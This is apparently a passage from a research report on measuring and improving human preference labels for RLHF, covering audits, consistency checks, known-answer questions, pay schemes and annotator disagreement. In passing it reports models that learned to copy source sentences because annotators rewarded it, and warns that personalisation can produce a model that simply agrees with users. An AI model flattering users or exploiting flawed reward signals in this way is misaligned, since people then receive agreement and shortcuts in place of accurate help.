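The number *c* measures how closely careful annotators and the expert agree. For one pair, it is 4(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½), where *p* is the share of careful annotators who would pick the first answer and *q* is the expert's chance of picking it. The formula uses the average of this value over all pairs. If *p* and *q* are both 90%, *c* is 0.64. If both are 60%, it is only 0.04, because even two careful people often disagree on such a close pair.

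Suppose a company wants to tell an effort of 80% from full effort. It accepts a 5% chance of passing an annotator who works at 80% and wants an 80% chance of passing one who makes a full effort. If these annotators agree with the expert at rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, the company needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

audited labels per annotator. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

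| *c* | Agreement at 80% effort | Agreement at full effort | Audited labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 65% | about 1,600 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | about 310 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 95% | about 70 |

To tell a good annotator from a bad one, an expert needs to check 70 labels when the right choice is usually clear, but 1,600 when it usually isn't. An annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, the rate in Liu and colleagues' illustration, would need more than a week to produce that many.

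They also estimated the best any audit could do on four public preference datasets. For three of them, it took roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce the risk of misjudging someone to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes the auditor knows what share of people would prefer each answer, which nobody knows in practice.

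Liu and colleagues conclude that weekly expert audits are infeasible. A company that could pay experts to check several hundred labels per annotator every week could pay them to do the labelling instead. It would then have the same problem of finding out whether the experts were any good. To solve it, the company needs some other standard, such as a test that a program must pass, because a more senior expert would only add another opinion.

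The company could also spread an audit over several weeks, but on a six-week contract the result might arrive after most of the labels. Sometimes it would be cheaper not to look for careless annotators. At an effort of 80%, coin flips make about 10% of an annotator's labels wrong, and the company could offset these random errors by buying about 1.6 times as many labels. But the effort model includes only careful judgement and coin flips, so it leaves out an annotator who always picks the longer answer.

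### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper test, the self-consistency check, in which the company gives an annotator some items twice and counts how often the two labels match. Nobody has to decide which label is right, and the test doesn't penalize annotators for unusual tastes. The formula for agreement is the same, except that *c* depends on how often a careful annotator repeats a choice. If careful annotators do so 95% of the time, *c* is 0.9 and about 70 repeated items are enough in the example above.

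The advantage depends on careful annotators being consistent. When Liu and colleagues simulated bonus schemes, they assumed that fully attentive annotators would repeat their choices 99% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared personalised chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 58.6% where they had first called one answer only slightly better.

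If those participants were all paying full attention, *c* would be about 0.36, and the company would need roughly 1,100 repeated items per annotator. The sample is small, and the calculation treats the study's five-point scale as a choice between two answers. Still, the estimate suggests that self-consistency checks, like expert audits, work poorly on close pairs. Annotators would be more consistent if the two judgements were closer together in time, but partly because they would remember their earlier choices, including those made at random.

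An annotator with a consistent bias easily passes a check of whether their answers stay the same over time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the company means something else, such as "emotionally supportive". This person's answers may hardly change from one day to the next. To find the problem, the company would have to ask annotators how they understand the criterion, or look for groups of annotators who respond differently to the same items.

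Consistency checks also miss some careless habits. Repeating a comparison with the answers in reverse order exposes an annotator who always picks the first one, because their choices will contradict each other, but not one who always picks the longer answer. That annotator can be 100% consistent without reading either answer, while a careful colleague who wavers over close pairs scores lower.

Dropping inconsistent annotators can also change what the data appear to show. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback and found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that inconsistent answers often come from people with no settled opinion. If so, the filtered data may be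 better, but consistency alone cannot confirm this, because the remaining annotators may share a bias.

### Questions with known answers

A company can also mix in items whose answers it already knows, which are the easiest checks to interpret. An annotator with an effort of 80% gets about 90% of clear-cut questions right, because half of the 20% answered by coin flip are also correct. This annotator has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 such questions right in a row, while a fully attentive annotator gets them all. So 29 questions can be enough to tell the two apart, where the expert needed between 70 and 1,600 labels.

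In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each annotator chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were known-answer questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

For 45 of the annotators, the two known-answer questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same questions with an added sentence identifying them as attention checks and specifying which answer to choose. The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven remaining pairs between annotators who passed and those who failed.

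| Type of known-answer question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told the annotator what to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated the two groups better, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7. This makes sense, since a person skimming the task can spot an explicit instruction and then go back to guessing. But the evidence is thin. Each of the seven questions is worth 14 points, so even the larger gap is less than one question per person. With only 45 people in each condition, the difference between the two gaps could be chance. The study also offered everyone the bonus, so it cannot show whether the bonus made people work harder.

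A more basic limit, as Liu, Cai and colleagues explain, is that known-answer questions have to be clear-cut. If careful people split evenly on an item, a "wrong" answer is no evidence about the person who gave it. They also chose the seven other pairs for having fairly clear answers, so the experiment shows that people who fail easy questions do worse on other easy questions. It is weak evidence of who judges well when a confident answer contains a subtle mistake. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study nearly always marked down answers to the wrong request, but they missed most of the errors in authoritative-sounding answers.

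*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also shows that attentive annotators can judge inconsistently. Its annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. They gave identical answers the top rating in 46 of 48 judgements. But when they saw an ordinary pair again after a delay, they repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases. Most of the changes must have been small, since ratings moved by a third of a point on average. Even so, nobody could have told from the near-perfect scores on identical pairs how stable the other ratings would be.

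The choice of questions can also introduce bias. Liu, Cai and colleagues had a reward model pick the pairs it was most certain about. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. This is an inexpensive way to find clear-cut items, which the paper suggests experts could then review. But a reward model that has learned to favour long answers may be most certain about pairs where the longer answer was labelled as better. Without expert review, the company could reward annotators for sharing the model's bias.

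The paper recommends using a few dozen to a hundred known-answer questions, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set. A well-funded company can keep writing new ones. It can even include difficult questions if it has a standard for judging the answers, as with a medical claim that specialists have checked or a program that demonstrably fails.

### Paying annotators according to the checks

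Checks can also change how people work if pay depends on them. Economists study this with the principal-agent model, in which the company (the principal) wants careful work but cannot see how much effort the annotator (the agent) puts in. The annotator would rather put in less effort, so the company has to base pay on something it can see, such as the share of known-answer questions the annotator gets right.

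Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two kinds of contract. A bonus contract pays a fixed amount plus a bonus to anyone who reaches a pass mark. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure the company's loss relative to an imaginary company that can see effort directly. With *n* checks per annotator, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a bonus contract and to 1/*n* under a linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by a little more than half under the bonus contract and by three-quarters under the linear one. They also prove that no other kind of contract can make the loss shrink faster than the linear one does.

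The bonus contract does worse because effort well above the pass mark earns nothing extra. As the number of checks grows, luck matters less, so an annotator can work closer to the mark without much risk of missing the bonus. The company can raise the mark, but some careful people will then miss it by bad luck. Most people dislike gambling with their income, so the company has to pay them more to accept the contract. Under a linear contract, every additional check passed earns a little more, and one unlucky answer reduces pay only slightly.

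Earlier theory had predicted much better results from bonuses, with a loss that falls exponentially as checks increase. That result assumed that annotators choose from a short list of effort levels, such as "careful" and "careless", that are different enough for a test to tell apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues let effort vary continuously, so that an annotator can always slack off slightly. Liu, Cai and colleagues then showed that the slower rate for bonuses holds for a broad class of statistical tests of effort.

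The quality of the checks matters under either contract. For an annotator with 80% effort, one check with *c* at 0.9 gives about 18 times as much information about effort as one with *c* at 0.3. A company with poor checks would therefore need many times more of them to get the same result.

These theorems describe an idealised annotator, and only field experiments on pay can show how real people respond. They also assume that trying harder is the only way to pass more checks. If a company paid for self-consistency, an annotator could earn the full amount by always choosing the longer answer. If it paid for agreement with an expert, annotators would have a reason to guess the expert's tastes and ignore their own judgement. Either incentive would replace random errors with a systematic bias.

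### Judging annotators by the finished model

The company ultimately wants a better model, but Liu, Wang and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to judge annotators by how the model turns out. The company pools each person's labels with those of other annotators, and often with labels from AI models, before training. It then evaluates the model on dozens of measures, long after the annotator did the work.

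By a rough calculation, one bad annotator would have very little effect on the trained model. An annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week for six weeks supplies about 0.4% of the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2. If that person chose at random, half of those labels would be wrong, which would add at most 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, 10 points of extra error usually lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, so one useless annotator would lower it by less than 0.2 points. To detect such a small change, the company would have to retrain the model without that person's labels and compare the two versions on several hundred thousand prompts. Even then, the difference might come from random variation between training runs.

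Larger groups of annotators are easier to assess. The Llama 2 team could see that the choice of vendor affected its finished model, because each vendor supplied a substantial share of the data. A company can use such a comparison to decide which vendor to keep, but not to find out which of a vendor's annotators caused a problem.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training label changes a reward model's performance on a separate set of comparisons, without retraining the model. The researchers reversed some labels in Anthropic's public dataset to imitate annotators who favour long or sycophantic answers. Their method detected the reversed labels better than the alternatives they tried. A company could add up these estimates for each annotator, but only if it already had a set of comparisons free of the bias it was looking for.

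## When annotators disagree without anyone being wrong

Careful annotators disagree about the right label for many pairs of answers, but companies usually check annotators' work on the assumption that a careful person would choose the right one. A company that mistakes this disagreement for carelessness will pay for retraining that cannot help, so it first needs to know why its annotators disagree.

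### Four reasons for a split vote

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied split votes in two public datasets. In one example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator, a number with a special role in modular arithmetic, and one answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who took this for a correct solution would probably change the label if someone pointed out the mistake.

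Annotators also disagree when a prompt is unclear. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a common type of database. One answer was a first-person introduction describing a robust and scalable server. The other showed a server's command prompt, ready for input. Both do what the user asked, and the disagreement would end if the user explained the purpose of the role-play.

Annotators may also have different tastes or values. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. An annotator who wants every consideration and one who wants a quick reply can read both answers carefully and still disagree about which is better. Annotators could also disagree about two answers to a question on acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, since one answer listed some and the other said there were none.

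Finally, an annotator may have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. If this person had to choose between "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and "Hello! What can I do for you?", they might well choose differently the next day.

The recorded label looks the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, the company has to go back to the annotator and point out the error, supply the missing context, or ask again later.

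### How often annotators agree

AI companies have published agreement rates for their own data since the early years of RLHF, including OpenAI for InstructGPT, Anthropic for its helpful and harmless data, and Meta for Llama 2. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 computer science students relabel 720 of Anthropic's items, with two students judging each one.

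| Data | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Annotators who produced the training data, with one another | about 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | A separate group of annotators, with one another | about 77% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Anthropic's researchers with its crowd workers | about 63% |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Three annotators per item in the final evaluation | 0.37 to 0.55, corrected for chance |
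| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Two students per item | 59% |
| Deep research reports, 2026 | Experts with one another | 71.4% |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend. Anthropic's 63% measures agreement between crowd workers and researchers, not among the crowd workers themselves. The students could say that neither answer was better, so two of them choosing at random would have agreed only about 36% of the time, compared with 50% if they had to pick one of two answers. The students actually chose opposite answers on 19% of items.

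The students also rated each answer separately, on a scale of 1 to 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the answer each student rated higher with the one the student chose directly. The two matched only 60% of the time, about as often as different students agreed with each other when using the same format.

The items that divided students most also changed with the format, and the two sets overlapped by only about a quarter. With two votes per item, some of this must be chance. The instructions were also deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, so a stricter guideline might have produced more consistent labels. But the result makes it harder to believe that a company could list the contested items once and set them aside.

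### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref, where four annotators had judged each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, where three to five had. They counted a pair as contested if annotators favoured different answers and at least one felt strongly about it. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded what seemed to have divided the annotators.

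| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Annotators also disagree about refusals, sometimes about which of two ways of refusing was better.

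If these samples are representative, errors contributed to split votes on 5% to 6% of all pairs. More careful annotators could settle many of those, but they would do little for the much larger number of pairs where people disagreed over length or format.

Annotators prefer longer answers on average, but the figures for length show that individuals often want different amounts of detail. A company that removes the average preference for length from its reward model still has to choose how long answers should be, and some users will dislike that length.

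Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotator error. But they based this on their own reading of the pairs, and when three of them classified the same examples, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6). An annotator who picks the longer answer without reading either one causes the same split as a colleague who likes detail. The study shows that most split votes have reasonable explanations, but it can't confirm that those were the annotators' real reasons.

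### When there is no opinion to record

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether these labels record preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

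The paper places annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about what anyone values, to genuine preferences, which stay stable over time and under different wordings and predict what people choose. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention, fall in between. For example, one annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The paper treats task failures separately, such as a rating of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message, which the same annotator rated 1 on another occasion.

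A company can place a response on the spectrum by repeating an item after a delay, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, or comparing the annotator's views on related items. Answers that are inconsistent over time suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as task failures and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, the figures do not show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a stable preference about the exchange.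 They could not do so for any of the 18 exchanges that were greetings or similar pleasantries.

One test of how wording affects ratings used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Two prompts asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, but in different technical language. One annotator rated one prompt 100 and the other 0. About 24% of annotators rated the two more than 30 points apart, and 22% did the same for a pair of questions about finding security flaws in software.

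The averages matter more than the individual shifts for a company that can afford many annotators. On the software questions, individual shifts nearly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators would fix the problem for the software questions but not for the reactor prompts, where the wording moved people in the same direction. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone could argue that people have good reason to find "ignoring alarms" more reckless.

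The researchers found that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. They measured consistency by comparing the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of random samples of that person's ratings, rather than by using repeated items. They then split the annotators at the median and simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts produce 18.6%.

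The measure may also count careful annotators as inconsistent, because someone who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will have widely spread ratings. On average, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that much. The result shows that the choice of annotators can change safety labels, but it doesn't establish which half was closer to the truth.

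Basic tests of this kind are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250 to the cost. A company cannot avoid the problem by hiring different annotators, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. But it could stop collecting fine-grained ratings of greetings and let annotators say they have no preference. Survey answers change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know".

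### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists each rated the same 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, they scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

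The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 are poor by a common rule of thumb. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

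Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly the model explained its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, including 163 that the first gave a 2. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted the model to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help.

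Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging fails here because the result matches nobody's clinical judgement. An average of 3 on boundaries would represent neither the view that the reminder is essential nor the view that it is unnecessary. They also doubt that discussion or longer training would help. A meeting to settle disputes only makes sense if there is a correct answer to find, and one of the psychiatrists remarked that there is no blood test for a good response. Longer training might only teach the psychiatrists to conform.

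Averaging causes a different problem in preference training, which uses only the order of two answers. Suppose the lenient psychiatrist gives two answers a 4 and a 5, and the strict one gives both a 2. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the lenient psychiatrist alone decides which answer ranks higher, and the strict standard has no effect.

The low correlations also make the disagreement look larger than it was. They count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, and they fall when the answers are similar in quality. A typical rating was only about half a point from the average of the three. The panel was very small, and each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so the study can't show how often they would have rated the same answer differently a second time.

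### Whether there is an answer to restore

There is no standard for judging the two necklace answers, just as there was none for the goldfish poems, so quality control cannot correct anyone's label. The company can still raise agreement by retraining annotators or hiring people who think alike, but that changes whose taste the labels reflect without making them more accurate.

This argument holds for disagreements over tastes and values, but not for split votes with other causes. Reviewers can correct accidental errors, and the company can add context to unclear prompts and leave out questions that people have no opinion about.

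Doing nothing about differences in taste is also a choice, because training can favour the majority far beyond its share. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the longer of two answers, and the model originally gives each equally often. In the idealised version of training, with the penalty for drifting from the original model set at 0.1, the model ends up giving the longer answer about 98% of the time, so the 40% who wanted the shorter one almost never get it.

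The reliability scores of Huang and colleagues can also reduce the influence of annotators whose tastes consistently differ from the majority's, although the paper describes its "true" preference as a statistical summary, not a single correct answer.

### Settling disputes by guideline

The company can instead decide the matter itself, for example by requiring the model to identify itself as an AI in every conversation about mental health. Annotators would then have a standard, and reviewers could check their labels against it. Jafari and colleagues object that settling the dispute would force one psychiatrist to abandon a clinical philosophy. That is true if the psychiatrists have to say what they believe, but much less so if they only have to apply a published rule they may disagree with.

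Writing such a rule takes little work compared with relabelling a dataset, but taking responsibility for it is harder. Frequent reminders may discourage people from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but they may also drive away users who have no other support. A guideline favours the view of whoever writes it. As with InstructGPT's guideline, high agreement among annotators afterwards would not show that the rule was wise.

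Guidelines also have gaps. A company can write a rule for when to use headings, but not one that determines which of two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" is the better poem.

A sensible rule may even lower a model's test scores. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI model as the judge. In 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request and lost in five of them. If a company tells its model to refuse or ask questions in such cases, the model will score lower on this benchmark.

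### Keeping the spread of opinions

Another option is to record how far people disagree and train the reward model to predict it. Zhang and colleagues give each answer an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which describes how much annotators differ about it. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a normal distribution:

$$r(A) - r(B) \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

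Here ρ accounts for annotators' tendency to judge similar answers alike. A difference of less than half a point in either direction counts as a tie. Suppose A leads by 1 point on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, about 84% of annotators prefer A and almost nobody prefers B. If it is 2, about 60% prefer A and 23% prefer B. An ordinary reward model would score A one point higher in both cases.

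On MultiPref, the new model predicted annotators' choices as well as a standard one, with an accuracy of about 66%, but it was better at recognising strongly contested pairs. Given one contested pair and one on which annotators agreed, it would pick out the contested pair 61.5% of the time. The standard model would do so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Giving the standard model every individual vote did not help.

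This approach needs several labels per pair, at least for the data that trains the reward model, but it shows the company which pairs need care. The company can leave contested pairs out of training, teach the model to offer more than one interpretation, or have people review the model's behaviour on these topics. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to declare their clinical approach before they start, so that the company can see which views led to a disagreement.

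Recording the spread of annotators' answers protects minority views among them, but it does nothing for people who were never asked, such as patients and carers. It can also make non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no real opinion, look like diversity of opinion. The model still has to respond to the user, so the company needs a rule for turning the spread into an answer.

### Fitting models to different users

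The company could give different people different answers instead of choosing a single winner. This suits the necklace question well, and a setting for short or long replies would need no preference labels. Learning people's tastes from their choices takes more data. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real preference for longer answers, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing one in someone who picks the longer answer only half the time. It then needs about 15 comparisons from a person who picks the longer answer 80% of the time, and about 150 from a person who picks it 60% of the time.

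Dsouza and Kovatchev cite a 2024 method for learning different users' preferences that beat earlier approaches by 10 to 25%. But research of this kind had relied on simulated disagreements, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The researchers chose what people disagreed about and how often, while real users disagree in less regular ways. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a personalised model needs stable preferences to learn, and a person who scores the same greeting at both 10 and 100 has no stable preference about it.

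Personalisation favours each user's own view, which is reasonable for the length of an answer but risky when the user is mistaken or unwell. Someone who likes to hear that they are right would get a model that agrees with them. Jafari and colleagues think a mental health service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. A general chatbot can't do this in advance, because it doesn't know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

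## Whether higher pay and expert annotators give better labels

Spending more on each label can buy more effort, skill or time. A bonus may persuade a hurried annotator to read both answers to the end, but it won't help them find the flaw in a proof they can't follow. A mathematician could find it, but might need more than two minutes.

### When money buys effort

In 2009, Mason and Watts varied what they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do short online tasks for small sums. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. The researchers attributed this to anchoring, in which workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. Paying by quota, where workers earn money by finishing a set amount, did lead to better work at lower cost than paying an equivalent rate per item. Another large experiment,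 *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, also found that performance pay increased the quantity of work.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues studied when pay improves quality. They ran four tasks on the same website with a base payment of $0.50 and offered some workers another $1 for good work.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of the $1 bonus |
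|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted spelling mistakes | Yes | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Judging whether two pictures are identical | Yes | More correct answers |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No clear effect (95.2% of words correct without it) |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No clear effect (75.4% of words correct without it) |

In the first spelling experiment, with 1,000 participants, workers earned the bonus if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Paying the extra dollar unconditionally improved the results just as much but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97.

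Ho and colleagues suspect that people worked harder for the unconditional dollar because they weren't sure they would be paid. Customers on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, and the worker then loses the payment and some reputation. To test this explanation, the researchers promised some workers that they would be paid if they found just one mistake. When there was no performance bonus, these workers found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the promise. Fear of rejection could also explain why Mason and Watts saw no effect on quality, since their instructions may already have shown workers how much effort was enough.

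A five-cent bonus made little difference, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. Offering a bonus only to workers who found every mistake that others had found was not clearly better than offering no bonus, perhaps because some people gave up.

The result for accented speech is the most instructive. Workers got a quarter of the words wrong, so they had plenty of room to improve, but none of the three bonus targets made a difference. They were probably already making out as many words as they could.

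Ho and colleagues therefore advise customers to run a small pilot at fixed pay and see whether people who take longer do better. The pilot costs little, though a correlation wouldn't prove that extra time causes better work. An AI company could run the same test on preference labels if it had a standard for judging which labels are better. Whether extra time helps would probably depend on the item. With more effort, an annotator can check a date or run a program, but noticing that an argument rests on the wrong legal doctrine takes legal training.

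Bonuses also need a fair measure of quality. Judging workers by comparing the errors they found worked for spelling because whether a word is misspelled doesn't depend on who checks it. *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters* reports that Mechanical Turk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their fellow workers' answers. With chatbot answers, the same scheme could reward wrong labels. An annotator who recognizes that a confident answer is wrong, but expects colleagues to believe it, would earn more by choosing it.

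### How OpenAI fixed its summary labels

In OpenAI's early work on summaries, a well-documented case, better treatment of annotators coincided with much better labels. In the first attempt, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, annotators hired through the vendor Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. Models trained on up to 60,000 of these choices learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

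The annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. They even preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time.

One explanation the researchers offered was that the guideline required annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written examples. But accuracy couldn't explain why annotators preferred copying to summaries written by people. The researchers also suspected that some annotators looked mainly for copied text because that is quick to check.

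Scale AI tested its workers with known-answer questions. It built these questions from items on which several trusted annotators agreed, so if those annotators used the same shortcut, the test would have favoured workers who used it too. OpenAI was also training the model while the labels came in, so some of a poor annotator's labels could have shaped the reward model before the checks identified that person.

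A year later, OpenAI tried again with Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe what changed:

- The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few annotators, discussed their disagreements with them, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group.
- New annotators completed paid training. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
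- Annotators earned an hourly wage however many comparisons they finished, so rushing brought no extra money.
- Before reading a post, annotators wrote down what they understood from each summary. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed once they knew the story.
- Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements on a video call. The researchers gave regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers.
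- OpenAI collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them.

The annotators now agreed with the researchers as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The raw percentages for the two years are not comparable, because people are less likely to agree by chance when choosing among four summaries than between two. The last two rows of the table correct for chance agreement, as kappa does.

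| Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Researchers with one another | 61% | 73% |
| Researchers with annotators | 38% | 77% |
| Researchers with one another, corrected for chance | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Researchers with annotators, corrected for chance | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The 2019 paper gives agreement between researchers and annotators as 46% in its main text but 38% in its detailed table. Using 46% would raise the corrected value to 0.28, still far below the researchers' agreement with one another. The 77% from 2020 comes from the comparisons that the researchers had checked most. Stiennon and colleagues estimate about 73% across all the training data.

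The fault that prompted the changes largely disappeared. Annotators now gave low scores to summaries that copied the opening of a Reddit post. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

For news articles, however, the new annotators still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. Some of what looked like poor labelling in 2019 may therefore have been a fair judgment of weak human-written summaries.

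The reward model was also still biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

The evidence doesn't show that higher pay caused the improvement. OpenAI changed the instructions, training, selection, timing and form of payment together, and the 2019 paper doesn't report how Scale AI paid its workers. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, guaranteed pay reduced effort. OpenAI's hourly wage may have worked because it came with feedback and the risk of dismissal.

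Stiennon and colleagues report that the training data took thousands of annotator hours and "significant researcher time", which they don't quantify. If the annotators spent 5,000 hours on the roughly 65,000 comparisons in the published dataset, each comparison took a little under five minutes on average. At $20 an hour, their wages would total $100,000, which is trivial for a large AI company today.

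The method used the researchers' own judgement as the standard, which was reasonable for summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues warn that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. OpenAI nevertheless kept part of the method for InstructGPT, screening annotators partly by how well they agreed with researchers, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

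### Working conditions that weaken effort

OpenAI's annotators in 2020 had paid training, hourly wages and researchers who answered their questions. Many data workers have none of these. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of the workers who had a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

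Two-thirds of the surveyed workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. A worker with the median 29 paid hours and another eight hours of unpaid waiting earns about $11.80 an hour when all that time is counted. If such workers are paid by the task, they have good reason to rush while tasks are available. However, the survey did not measure label quality, and it covers data work in general, including rating search results.

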